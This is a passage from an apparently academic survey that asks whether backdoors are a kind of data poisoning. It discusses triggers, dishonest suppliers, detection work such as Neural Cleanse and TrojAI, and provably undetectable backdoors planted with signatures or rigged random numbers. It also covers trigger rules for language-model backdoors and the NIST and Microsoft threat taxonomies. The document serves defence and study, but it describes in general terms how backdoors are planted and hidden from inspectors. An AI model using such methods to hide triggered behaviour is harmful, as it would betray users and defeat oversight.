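Other surveys treat backdoors as a separate class, for four main reasons. One is that a backdoor preserves the model's accuracy on clean inputs. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) write in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that a poisoning attack conventionally aims "to degrade the model overall inference accuracy for clean samples". They compare this to a denial-of-service attack, which makes a computer system unusable. They add that conventional poisoning is untargeted, meaning the attacker doesn't mind which classes the model gets wrong, while a backdoor usually makes the model predict one class the attacker has chosen.

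Preserved accuracy distinguishes backdoors from older poisoning attacks, but not from more recent ones. Shafahi and colleagues' poisoned images barely lowered accuracy, and the attacker chose both the input to be misclassified and the wrong answer. Li and colleagues therefore divide data poisoning into a "classical" kind, which makes a model worse in general, and an "advanced" kind, which, like a backdoor, makes it misclassify particular inputs while it handles the rest correctly. They even attribute backdoors and advanced poisoning to the same underlying cause, the "excessive learning ability of models".

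Some attacks preserve accuracy but use neither a trigger nor a chosen input. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* describes "sponge" poisoning, which makes a model slower to answer. The answers stay correct, so a customer who checks only accuracy would accept the model.

The contrast that Gao and colleagues had in mind already fit the Berkeley axes, as the difference between availability and integrity violations. Biggio and Roli could classify backdoors as integrity violations without creating a new class. Clean accuracy is therefore a reason to divide poisoning attacks by goal, but it does not show that backdoors aren't poisoning.

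### The trigger

A better reason to separate the two is that a backdoor needs a trigger. Li and colleagues point out that "there is no trigger in advanced data poisoning" and that the attacker does not have to modify the target input. But this kind of poisoning works on only a few particular inputs, while a trigger works on inputs that did not exist when the attacker planted the backdoor.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a standard set of tests for poisoning attacks, identifies two differences between backdoor attacks and poisoning attacks without a trigger. A backdoor attacker alters the input when the model is used, and the attack works on any image with the trigger instead of on one particular image. The paper calls the second difference "not essential" because an attack without a trigger could also target a whole collection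 of images.

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* divides attacks mainly by the first difference. One chapter covers "training-only" poisoning attacks, and a separate one covers backdoors, which are attacks on both training and testing. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead count backdoors as poisoning, which they divide into two broad categories, backdoor and "triggerless" attacks. The two works classify backdoors differently even though they share three authors and agree about how the attacks work. The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues covers only attacks that modify data, so every backdoor in it is also a case of data poisoning, which makes it natural to include backdoors under poisoning there.

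The surveys also differ on what a backdoor attacker controls during inference, when the model is in use. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* gives the attacker "(limited) access to inputs during inference". In a comparison table, Li and colleagues describe the inference stage as "out of control" for the attacker, although they list the attacked samples as modified in the same row. The two statements are compatible if the attacker can put a sticker on a sign but cannot interfere with the program that reads it. Li and colleagues mainly want to contrast backdoors with adversarial examples, whose makers often have to query the model many times.

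Neither description fits a trigger that occurs naturally. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's film-review classifier responded to the name Ed Wood, which reviewers typed without any involvement from an attacker. Li and colleagues call such backdoors "semantic" and give the example of an attacker who assigns a false label to every training picture of a green car. The trained model then misclassifies green cars, even though nobody has altered a picture or a car.

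This looks very similar to an attack by Jagielski and colleagues that *Wild Patterns Reloaded* classes as targeted poisoning. Their attack targets a whole subpopulation of inputs, which the attacker selects by shared features or by grouping similar examples. In both attacks, false training data teaches the model to mishandle every input with certain natural features, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything once the model is in use. Perhaps the best way to tell them apart is by whether the attacker can give a new input the feature at will. Anyone can paint a car green or mention Ed Wood, but it may be difficult to move an input into a statistical group. This is a difference of degree, so some cases will be borderline.

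The condition that activates a backdoor may not involve the input. Li and colleagues include TrojanNet, by Guo and colleagues, among backdoor attacks. TrojanNet hides a second network in the same weights as the first, and the second network appears only when someone rearranges the weights in a secret order. A definition that requires a trigger in the input would exclude it. The trigger still separates typical backdoors from typical targeted poisoning better than clean accuracy does, but its presence doesn't show whether the attacker used false data to plant the backdoor.

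### The supplier as attacker

The third reason is that the attacker may supply the model. Gao and colleagues place data poisoning at the stages where the victim collects and prepares data. They say a backdoor attacker can act at every stage except the final test, when the attacker must avoid notice. They list six opportunities for attack: the code of a deep-learning framework, outsourced training, pretrained models, data collection, collaborative learning among many users, and the period after deployment.

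Li and colleagues reduce the possibilities to three cases, depending on what the victim takes from someone else.

| Taken from a third party | What the attacker controls | What the defender controls |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The training data | The data, the training, the model and how it is used |
| Training platform | The training data and the training | The finished model and how it is used |
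| Finished model | The training data, the training and the model | How the model is used, and the model itself if the files are available |

Each row of the table gives the attacker more control and the defender less than the row above. An attack designed for one row also works in the rows below it, and a defence designed for one row also works in the rows above it. A company can use this ordering to help decide which risks it faces.

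It does not show that backdoors are a separate class, though. The sunglasses attack belongs in the first row, so a backdoor attacker need not be a supplier. A dishonest supplier could also use attacks other than backdoors. Cinà and colleagues note in their shorter article that targeted poisoning would pass a customer's accuracy test. A training firm could therefore deliver a model poisoned this way, even though published attacks had assumed an outsider who tampers with the data.

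The range of possible attackers counts against the narrow view that backdoors are a kind of data poisoning, because a supplier can plant a backdoor in many ways without using false data. Gao and colleagues separate backdoors from data poisoning, but they use the term "code poisoning" for tampered software, the first of their six openings for attack.

### Defences that need the data, and defences that don't

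If backdoors need different defences, that is a practical reason to list them separately, even if the definitions overlap. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* sorts defences by what the defender must have: the training data, a separate set of clean examples, control of the training, or access to the model's parameters. Filtering, which removes suspicious examples before training, requires the training data. Tran and colleagues, for example, found that poisoned examples tend to leave a statistical trace in a network's representations of its training set. A company that downloads a finished model has no training set to examine, so it has to inspect the model itself.

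The choice between filtering and inspection depends on how the attack reached the model and who has the data, not on whether there is a trigger. A company that trains its own models might filter out both the stickered stop signs of a backdoor attack and the frog pictures of a targeted attack, since both are in its data. Some training methods also help against both kinds of attack. Li and colleagues report that Hong and colleagues weakened backdoors and ordinary poisoning by limiting the influence of any single training example and adding random noise.

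Some inspection methods, however, are specific to triggers. The best-known early one is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. For each class, the program searches for the smallest change that would make the network assign many different images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, that change is probably a trigger, or something that works like one. This search would be a poor way to find targeted poisoning, which doesn't rely on a single change applied to many images.

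According to Li and colleagues, the pattern that Neural Cleanse recovers is usually quite different from the attacker's, and attacks that send different inputs to different wrong classes can evade it. But working backwards from a model to its trigger became one of the main approaches in a large American research programme.

### What TrojAI found

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get models from vendors or public repositories and cannot see how they were trained. Searching datasets for poisoned examples was outside the programme's initial scope.

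The test teams built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans, and research groups submitted programs to detect the trojaned ones. The models ranged from tiny classifiers for computer security to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. To make the trojaned image classifiers, the testers added triggers to training pictures and changed the labels, which is data poisoning even by the narrow definition. The programs received only the models, so they had to find the trojans without examining the training data.

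Two approaches did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It was fast and worked well on small models when the detector had other models for comparison, but it was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, needed far more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions.

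The definition of a trojan caused trouble for both kinds of detector. Reese and colleagues define a trojan as a backdoor that makes a network behave in a specific way when it receives a specific trigger. But a network that regularly gets one class wrong may have a trojan or may just be badly trained, and false alarms of this sort were a major problem throughout the programme. Adversarial examples also made detection harder, because a patch that an attacker discovers can have much the same effect as one an attacker planted. The testers tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples so that the planted triggers would stand out, but this did not fully solve the problem.

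The programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model develops without an attacker. A classifier might learn to associate cows with grass, for example, and anyone who noticed could exploit the mistake. The word "backdoor" implies that somebody planted the weakness, but an inspector who finds that a patch changes a model's answers may therefore be unable to tell from the model alone whether anybody did.

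Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a trojan completely without harming the model is still an unsolved problem. They are even more pessimistic about large language models, for which they call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They argue that there are too many possible texts to search and that triggers can be subtle, such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The programme's evidence on this point is limited. Only 194 of its models, about 1%, belonged to the rounds on large language models, and detectors designed for images often needed a lot of work before they could handle text.

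### An undetectable backdoor

Inspection also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a dishonest firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

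Let h be a classifier from honest training and h̃ the backdoored one, each giving the answer 1 or −1. The firm has a procedure, Activate, that takes an input x and the key bk and returns a very similar input x′, for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from h without the key. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

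Goldwasser and colleagues prove two kinds of result. The more general one applies to any classifier but assumes that the inspector can only send it inputs and read the answers. The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The holder hides a valid signature in a tiny change to an input, and the classifier reverses its answer when it detects the signature. If nobody can forge signatures, no efficient inspector can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree. The proof doesn't cover an inspector who can read the network and might notice the part that checks signatures.

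The other kind of result holds even when the inspector can see everything, including the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to a few simple learning methods, including random Fourier features, in which the trainer draws random features and fits a classifier to them, and a similar method for networks with one hidden layer. The dishonest firm runs the prescribed algorithm on the bank's data and cheats only when choosing the "random" numbers. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. For random Fourier features, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which cryptographers have linked to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

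Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a skilled attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient inspector can find. They conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", but they do not prove this for every backdoor. The version of their result in which the inspector sees everything also does not cover the deep networks in common use. They think backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable, because of the statistical traces that Tran and colleagues found.

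The random-number attack does not fit easily within the narrow definition of poisoning. The firm carries it out while training the model, but uses the data, labels and algorithm that the bank specified. Filtering the data would therefore not stop it. The natural defence is for the bank to supply the random numbers itself and require a mathematical proof that the firm used them.

### Why the method of planting matters for language models

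*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that poisoning limits what an attacker can hide. The result concerns the rule that decides whether an input counts as a trigger. The rule is simple if the trigger is a single secret word, and a defender who discovers the word can block it. But if the trigger were a style of writing or any text that passes a complicated test, an attacker could keep producing new triggers, and the defender would need to recover the rule itself.

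The rule V gives V(x) = 1 if the text x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 otherwise. Kaneko considers attackers who convey the rule to the model only through the labels of the training examples. If such an attacker can plant V using m examples, a defender with m examples of the same kind, correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers, can run the same training procedure. The resulting model will recognise triggers about as well as the attacker's model does, so the defender has reconstructed the rule. If V is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn from examples, the attacker's training will also fail to learn it, and the backdoor will not work.

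Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form with different secret keys. With an easily learned key, the attacker's and defender's success increased together. With a key chosen to make the rule as hard as a known cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

The theorem assumes that the defender has access to the whole model and already has enough examples of triggers, which might in practice come from investigating an attack. It is about reconstructing a known backdoor's rule, so a company can't use it to find out whether a model has a backdoor. It also excludes attackers who design the poisoned texts around the secret rule instead of only labelling them.

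Despite those limits, the theorem shows that how a backdoor is planted can affect the defence even when the behaviour is the same. The theorem does not cover an attacker who writes a secret rule directly into the weights or introduces it through the random numbers. The fourth reason for separation is therefore only partly right. The trigger makes some inspection methods possible, but whether filtering or reconstruction can work depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor.

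### Four hard cases

The table applies the tests to an ordinary backdoor (Chen and colleagues' sunglasses) and then to four harder cases. The "tampering" column corresponds to the wide definition of poisoning, and the last column to the narrow one.

| Attack | Tampering before use | Clean accuracy preserved | Trigger at use | A supplier could do it | Evidence in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
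| Sunglasses backdoor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Targeted poisoning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Single photograph as key | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Universal adversarial perturbation | No | Yes | Yes, in effect | Yes | No |
| Hand-edited network | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No |

The supplier column is the same for every attack, so it doesn't distinguish them, and the accuracy column barely does. The entry "mostly" is there because the hand-edited network in Bober-Irizar and colleagues' tests was 4.4 percentage points less accurate than one without a backdoor.

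Targeted poisoning differs from an ordinary backdoor only in that it has no trigger. If the trigger defines a backdoor, the two are different attacks, but they use the same method, and searching the training data might expose either.

The single photograph is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues planted mislabelled copies of one man's picture and called the picture a key, which makes the attack a backdoor. But nobody adds anything to the picture when the model is used, and it is the only picture known to be affected, which makes the attack look like targeted poisoning. Schwarzschild and colleagues would not consider the number of affected pictures decisive. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* separates the two classes by whether the attacker has access to the input. By that standard, the attack is a backdoor if the attacker holds the photograph up to the camera, but targeted poisoning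 if the attacker waits for somebody else to submit it. The same poisoned model could therefore result from either kind of attack, depending on the attacker's plan.

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model on many different inputs. An attacker uses it much like a backdoor trigger, and Gao and colleagues call it a "ghost" backdoor because it exists even in a clean model. They say a backdoor attacker can choose any pattern, whereas the maker of a universal perturbation must use one the model already responds to. They add that triggers usually succeed more often, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer.

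Li and colleagues add that adversarial attackers need repeated access to the model to calculate their changes. This distinction is weaker for universal perturbations, because the attacker can calculate the pattern once and reuse it. The Purdue attack also falls between adversarial attacks and backdoors, because it starts from a pattern that the network already responds to. Universal perturbations are ultimately not classed as backdoors because nobody tampered with the model. A definition of "backdoor" based only on the model's behavior would include them.

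The hand-edited network is the clearest case against counting all backdoors as poisoning under the narrow definition. It has a trigger, and everyone who discusses it calls it a backdoor, but it involves no false training examples. Anyone who counts it as poisoning must accept the wide definition, which also covers the bit flips, the added modules and perhaps the malicious chips.

### Goal and means as separate axes

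No single test in the table sorts all five attacks satisfactorily. The last column groups the sunglasses attack with targeted poisoning, and the trigger column groups it with the hand-edited network. Both groupings are useful, which suggests that "backdoor" describes what the attacker wants the model to do, while "poisoning", in the narrow sense, describes how the attacker makes that happen.

A classification could record an attack's goal separately from its means. The attacker's goal may be to make the model worse in general, to make it mishandle a few chosen inputs, or to make it misbehave whenever an input meets a condition. The means would be what the attacker changes: the training data, the training code, the random numbers, the weights, the architecture, the computer's memory or the chip. Chen and colleagues' "backdoor poisoning attack" would then be classified as a backdoor planted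 through data.

Parts of this scheme already exist. Biggio and Roli's table plots goals against the attacker's capabilities, but it includes too few capabilities. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov sorted backdoors by whether the attacker changes the data, the model or the code. Reese and colleagues name three ways to insert a backdoor: data poisoning, "model weight poisoning" and changes to the architecture. They say data poisoning is the most common in the research literature, which may help explain why so many authors treat the goal and the means as the same thing.

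Separating the axes also makes it easier to place unusual attacks. Clements and Lao's circuit responds to one image, so its goal resembles that of targeted poisoning, but the attack is carried out through a chip. The "sponge" attack uses false data to slow the model down. Neither attack requires a new top-level category or a wider meaning of "poisoning".

The two axes, goals and means, are not fully independent. An attacker who supplies the model can hardly ruin its general accuracy, because the customer would reject it. The architectural attack of Bober-Irizar and colleagues let an attacker cause errors but not choose which ones. Kaneko's theorem shows that an attacker who relies on labels alone cannot plant a working backdoor whose rule is too hard to learn. But most goals can still be achieved by several means, and a backdoor can be planted by any of those on the list.

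The main objection to giving each attack two labels is that it makes a catalogue of threats longer and harder to search. Catalogues often give each attack a single heading, so they have to put either the means or the goal first. If a catalogue lists backdoors by means, a defender learns whether to examine the data, the code or the model file, but attacks with the same effect end up in different places. If it lists them by goal, the defender learns that a good score on ordinary test inputs does not rule out a backdoor, but still has to work out where the tampering might have happened.

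## NIST and Microsoft in late 2019: one list without backdoors, one with

On 30 October 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards, published a draft list of attacks on machine learning that had no heading for backdoors. In November, Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published a list with separate rows for backdoors, poisoning and attacks on the supply chain. Only the Microsoft list cites BadNets, which had come out two years earlier.

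### NIST's tree of attacks

Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) wrote *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* to give researchers and practitioners a common vocabulary that future standards could use. The document is NIST draft report 8269. Tabassi worked at NIST, and the title page lists the other four authors under NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence and the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

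NIST's taxonomy is a tree with three main branches: attacks, defences and consequences. It classifies each attack by its target, its technique and how much the attacker knows about the model. When the model is in use, the attacker can try evasion or an "oracle" attack, which sends queries to learn about the model or its training data. During training, the attacker can read the data to build a substitute model to test attacks on, or can poison the system in one of the following ways.

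| Form of poisoning | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Indirect | Corrupts data before the victim processes it for training |
| Direct: data injection | Adds new examples and leaves the original ones unchanged |
| Direct: label manipulation | Changes the labels of existing examples |
| Direct: input manipulation | Changes the existing examples themselves |
| Direct: logic corruption | Tampers with the learning algorithm, which changes the training and the resulting model |

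Including logic corruption makes this definition of poisoning wide. It would cover the tampered loss code that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described a year later, even though their attacker adds nothing to the dataset. It is less clear whether the definition covers editing the weights of a finished network. Tabassi and colleagues write that logic corruption alters the model directly, but they define it as tampering with the learning algorithm, which an attacker who downloads a model may never touch.

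The draft's 104-entry glossary defines poisoning differently again. In its definition, a poisoning attack "aims to increase the number of misclassified samples at test time" by adding a few carefully designed examples to the training data. This opening fits backdoors badly, because a backdoor attacker wants few errors on ordinary test images. According to the entry's last sentence, the term can also include tampering with the algorithm, which covers some ways to plant a backdoor.

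The glossary has no entry for "backdoor", "trojan", "trigger" or "supply chain", though its scope was evidently broad enough to include backdoors. It has entries for some very specialised attacks, such as the "enchanting attack", which lures a game-playing program into a state the attacker has chosen. Tabassi and colleagues meant to leave out named algorithms, but they included two well-known ones for making adversarial examples.

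### The stop-sign attack in the tree

Suppose an engineer at the road-sign company wants to record the BadNets stop-sign attack using NIST's terms. The dishonest training firm has added pictures of stop signs with yellow stickers to the training data and labelled them as speed limit signs.

The engineer first has to choose a target. The firm attacked a machine-learning model trained on labelled examples, which falls under supervised learning in the tree. But the sticker reaches the model through a camera, and the tree lists the physical surroundings of a system's sensors as a separate target. The engineer can note both targets but cannot record that the attack on the model prepares for the attack with the sticker.

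Gu and colleagues added altered copies of the pictures and kept the originals, so the technique is direct poisoning by data injection. If the firm had set the parameters by hand, the engineer would probably have to choose logic corruption instead, even if the network responded to the same sticker in the same way.

To describe the attacker's knowledge, the engineer would choose "white box", which means knowing the model's architecture, parameters, training method and data. This is correct, but the firm knows these things because the company hired it to train the model. An outsider who stole the same information would get the same label.

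The sticker is the hardest part of the attack to classify. Evasion seems the closest technique, because someone puts the sticker on a sign when the model is in use. But Tabassi and colleagues say that attacks at this stage do not tamper with the model or its training data. They describe evasion as a search for a small change to the input that produces a large change in the model's error, and using a yellow Post-it note on a backdoored network requires no such search.

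The consequences come last, and a stop sign that the model reads as a speed limit sign is an integrity violation, specifically a "source-target misclassification". The glossary illustrates this term with the same error. Its example comes from a 2018 survey of adversarial attacks and doesn't include a sticker or any other condition.

The finished record would therefore describe an attacker with full knowledge who injected data into a supervised model, which then misread stop signs as speed limit signs. It would omit the sticker, the model's good score on ordinary signs and the attacker's role as supplier. The record could be identical for a saboteur inside the company who added ordinary stop signs labeled "speed limit". But testing the model on a few ordinary stop signs would probably expose only the saboteur's attack.

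The tree's defences also depend on the trainer being honest. Against poisoning, Tabassi and colleagues list "robust statistics", which limits how far bad examples can distort a model, and data sanitisation, which tests how examples affect accuracy and removes those that cause many errors. Sanitisation might well keep the pictures with stickers, because they cause few errors on ordinary signs, and the dishonest firm would be running the check anyway.

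The draft's glossary allows for an untrustworthy supplier by defining a "trust model" as a description of how far to trust each party to a system, including data owners, system providers and outsiders. But the tree has no attack that depends on a dishonest provider.

The tree suited backdoors in one respect, because it separated an attack's technique from its consequences. Earlier taxonomies had usually treated consequences as part of the attacker's intention. Tabassi and colleagues gave them their own branch because an attack's outcome also depends on the defences and may not be what the attacker wanted. This came close to classifying attacks separately by means and by goal. If the tree had included one more consequence, such as misbehaviour under a condition the attacker chose, it would have had a place for every backdoor, however the attacker planted it.

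### A taxonomy made from surveys

Tabassi and colleagues' method may explain why backdoors are missing. They searched by keyword for surveys of the field, reviewed more than a dozen, and looked for the themes and terms that seemed most common in them, rather than trying to list every known attack. Their main sources were five surveys, all of which they date to 2018. When definitions differed, they preferred recent, general and widely used ones.

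This is a reasonable way to find shared vocabulary, but it picks up new subjects slowly. Researchers have to publish enough about an attack for surveys to cover it, and several surveys have to use the same term before it counts as common. The first papers on backdoors in deep networks had appeared only in the second half of 2017, and the draft's reference list includes none of them.

The method does not fully explain the gap, though. *Wild Patterns*, by Biggio and Roli, was one of the five main sources, and it discusses backdoor and trojaning attacks and classes them as poisoning. Tabassi and colleagues may have thought that too few other surveys used the term "backdoor", or that "poisoning" already covered it. The second explanation would fit their wide definition of poisoning, but the glossary could still have included "backdoor" with a pointer to "poisoning attack". It has similar pointers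 for several other terms, including "causative attack".

NIST invited comments on the draft until 16 December 2019, and withdrew it in March 2023 when it published a replacement.

### An earlier list from Huawei

Huawei separated backdoors from poisoning before Microsoft did. Its *AI Security White Paper*, which has a 2018 copyright date, describes four typical attacks: evasion, poisoning, backdoors and model extraction (stealing a model or its training data by studying the model's answers). In the section on backdoors, Huawei cites BadNets and says that most such attacks happen when someone is producing or transferring a model.

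Huawei also recommended different defences for poisoning and backdoors. It suggested countering poisoning by filtering the training data, looking for statistical outliers and combining several models trained on different data. Its suggested defences against backdoors were filtering out inputs that might contain a trigger and removing neurons that the model does not need for its normal work. Huawei says that attackers typically implant backdoors by adding specific neurons to a network, but this is wrong for BadNets, in which Gu and colleagues left the architecture unchanged.

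It is hard to say which organisation had the idea first. Siva Kumar and colleagues say they developed a first version of the Microsoft list in 2018, then revised it after consulting teams at Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards bodies and governments.

### Microsoft's rows and the question of access

Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* for software developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers. It covers 11 kinds of deliberate attack and 6 kinds of accident, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase it was never instructed to avoid. During the consultation, the team noticed that developers and lawyers tended to think of attacks on machine learning as familiar software attacks, such as data theft. To show the difference, they included a column in the summary table on whether each attack "violates traditional technological notion of access/authorization".

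Microsoft's table marks the first seven attacks, including poisoning in row 2, as not violating traditional notions of access and authorisation. One example of poisoning is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations with users, some of whom corrupted it with what they wrote. They needed only ordinary Twitter accounts to send Tay messages, so a security team looking for stolen passwords or unauthorised logins would have found none.

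The answer is yes for the other four, including "Attacking the ML supply chain" in row 9 and "Backdoor ML" in row 10. In the supply-chain row, an attacker compromises a model that somebody downloads. In the backdoor row, a customer outsources some or all of the training to a malicious provider, who returns a model with a hidden trigger. The summary originally described the result as an algorithm "that doesn't work unless triggered", which sounds like a model that is usually useless. In the current web version, Siva Kumar and colleagues say more clearly that a specific trigger activates the backdoor.

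The column helps a company judge whether its ordinary security controls are likely to detect an attack. It is less reliable for distinguishing poisoning, supply-chain attacks and backdoors, because an attacker can carry out any of the three with or without breaking in.

| Attack | Using access the attacker already has | By breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Twitter users send messages to Tay | An intruder changes the prices on a data provider's website |
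| Supply-chain attack | Someone adds a backdoored model to the Caffe Model Zoo's public wiki | Someone breaks into the server that holds a model's parameters |
| Backdoor | Someone publishes poisoned documents for a language model to learn from | An intruder with administrator rights changes a model's weights in memory |

The data provider example comes from Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), which describes a company that trains its models on oil futures data from a trusted website. An attacker breaks into the website by SQL injection, which means sending it text that its database runs as a command. The guide lists this as data poisoning, although the break-in is a very traditional access violation.

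Gu and colleagues also used poisoned data, but the Microsoft list puts their attack in a separate row because of who carried it out. A customer who hires a training firm allows it to use the data, choose the settings and write the parameters. A malicious firm abuses this permission without technically exceeding it.

The summary gives a plain "Yes" both for backdoors and for providers who recover a customer's training data, but a longer table in the original document qualifies both answers. According to the table, backdoors involve a trusted party misusing its access, but the legal position may depend on the contract between the provider and the customer. For the recovery of training data, the table's comment is that there "may or may not actually be an access or authorization problem". The current web version keeps the summary but omits these longer comments.

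The summary records whether the attacker violates traditional notions of access, whereas these comments in the longer table cover the slightly different question of whether the attacker is "[technologically] misusing the system". A trusted insider can misuse a system without exceeding their permitted access. The longer table even describes the attacker as a "trusted party" in the row for software bugs, where the example is somebody who sends a corrupt image to an image-recognition system and needs no more trust than the users who talked to Tay.

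Siva Kumar and colleagues also use "authorised" in two senses. They define integrity as assurance that only authorised parties can modify a machine-learning system, yet they say that poisoning compromises integrity without violating authorisation. Both statements can be true of Tay, because its users had permission to send messages but not to retrain it. The list's authorisation column reflects only the permission to send messages.

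A backdoor planted by an outsider does not fit well in either row. The backdoor row requires a malicious provider, so it excludes Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack, which needs only poisoned photographs. The poisoning row does not involve a provider, but it lists only two goals, misclassifying specific examples and making the system unusable. The sunglasses attack fits neither goal well, because it works for anyone who puts on the glasses and leaves the system working normally for everyone else.

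### One paper in two rows

The main examples in both the supply-chain row and the backdoor row come from BadNets. Gu and colleagues treated outsourced training and downloaded models as two settings for the same attack. Siva Kumar and colleagues roughly assigned downloaded models to the supply-chain row and outsourced training to the backdoor row. But they copied the words "fully or partially" outsourced from BadNets, where partial outsourcing means downloading a model and fine-tuning it. A backdoored model from the Caffe zoo therefore belongs in both rows.

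The "supply chain" heading covers how a harmful model reaches its user, while the "backdoor" heading covers what the model does. An attacker could tamper with a downloaded model just to make it less accurate, or plant a backdoor in a model that nobody shares.

The supply-chain row also misreports some of the evidence by stating that an attacker can put "malicious code" into a popular model. A BadNet contains no added code, so a program that scans files for harmful instructions would find nothing.

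The row then cites the mismatched hash in the Caffe zoo as "indicating tampering", although Gu and colleagues had suspected a forgotten update. Right after reporting the mismatch, they wrote that "tampering with a model is unlikely to be detected", which may be the source of the mistake. They meant that since nobody had noticed the wrong hash, an attack would probably go unnoticed too. The claim of tampering is still in the current web version.

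The error also affects the legal questions that the original document attached to this row. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked whether repositories have a duty to check the models they host, whether a developer who unknowingly uses a bad model is liable to customers, and whether prosecutors could charge the person who tampered with it under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. These questions are sensible for a real attack, but in the Caffe example there may have been no attacker to prosecute.

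### What Microsoft did with the list

Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted the list to change how engineers worked, and they reported that Microsoft had revised its software development process across the organisation to include it. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (October 2020) described three documents for different readers: the list for engineers and policymakers, a threat-modelling guide for developers, and a "bug bar" for security incident responders. A bug bar is a table for deciding how serious a reported flaw is.

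The threat-modelling guide by Marshall and colleagues follows the rows of the list and rates the severity of most of them. Microsoft's severity levels, from highest to lowest, are Critical, Important, Moderate and Low.

| Row | Attack | Access violated, according to the list | Severity, according to the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altering a query to change the answer | No | Critical if it forces a chosen answer, otherwise Important |
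| 2 | Poisoning | No | Critical if targeted, Important if indiscriminate |
| 3 | Recovering private features or training data | No | Important, or Critical for sensitive data |
| 4 | Finding out whether a record was in the training data | No | Not rated, as a privacy issue |
| 5 | Copying a model by querying it | No | Important or Moderate |
| 6 | Making a model do a different task | No | Important to Critical |
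| 7 | Adversarial examples in the physical world | No | Critical |
| 8 | A provider recovering training data | Yes | Important or Moderate |
| 9 | Attacking the supply chain | Yes | Critical |
| 10 | Backdoor | Yes | Critical |
| 11 | Exploiting ordinary software bugs | Yes | Up to Critical |

Whether an attack violates an access rule does not predict its severity rating. Fooling a self-driving car with a strange light on a stop sign is rated Critical, although it violates no access rule. Recovery of ordinary training data by a provider is listed as violating one but is rated only Moderate. Targeted poisoning and backdoors are both Critical, so an incident responder who confused the two would still treat the problem as urgent. Within the poisoning row, the rating depends on the attacker's goal.

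The more important difference between the rows is the advice that goes with each. For poisoning, Marshall and colleagues recommend checking the training data daily for unusual changes, removing suspicious examples and choosing learning methods that tolerate bad data. For backdoors, they recommend training sensitive models in-house, getting data only from trusted sources and including the provider in the threat model. If a backdoor is found, they advise distrusting both the model and any training data from the same provider. For supply-chain attacks, they recommend using fewer outside models and datasets, and protecting connections to outside systems with authentication and encryption.

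This is an advantage over NIST's tree, where the engineer with the stickered stop signs would have found only defences that assume an honest trainer. But Microsoft's advice on backdoors, to train in-house, removes only the risk of a dishonest provider. It would not have stopped the sunglasses attack, because the company itself would have trained the backdoor into the model from the poisoned data.

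Marshall and colleagues also extended the supply chain to include data, whereas in BadNets it had begun with a finished model. They refer to a "data/model supply chain" and tell engineers to identify their data providers as well as any outside software and ready-made models. A hacked provider of oil prices is therefore both a source of poisoning and a weak point in the supply chain, and the engineer would need the advice from both rows.

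Although the three documents cite one another, they describe backdoors differently. In the list, a backdoor is hidden behaviour with a trigger. In the guide, the malicious provider "tampers with training data" so that the model misclassifies a certain virus as harmless. That description includes no trigger and could equally apply to targeted poisoning by a supplier. The bug bar, also by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), has an entry for a "Backdoored Algorithm from Malicious ML Provider", but in its current version the harm is that the provider can reconstruct private training data, such as faces. The list puts that attack in row 8. An incident responder whose road-sign model misreads signs with yellow stickers would not find that problem under the bug bar's entry.

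The current version of the bug bar also has no ratings of its own. Marshall and colleagues instead refer readers to a newer severity scale, which Microsoft announced in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (August 2023). Its ratings depend less on an attack's name than on the harm it can do. For example, Microsoft now rates an altered input as Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data without that user doing anything, and as Important if the user has to click on something first.

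### Machine-readable tags

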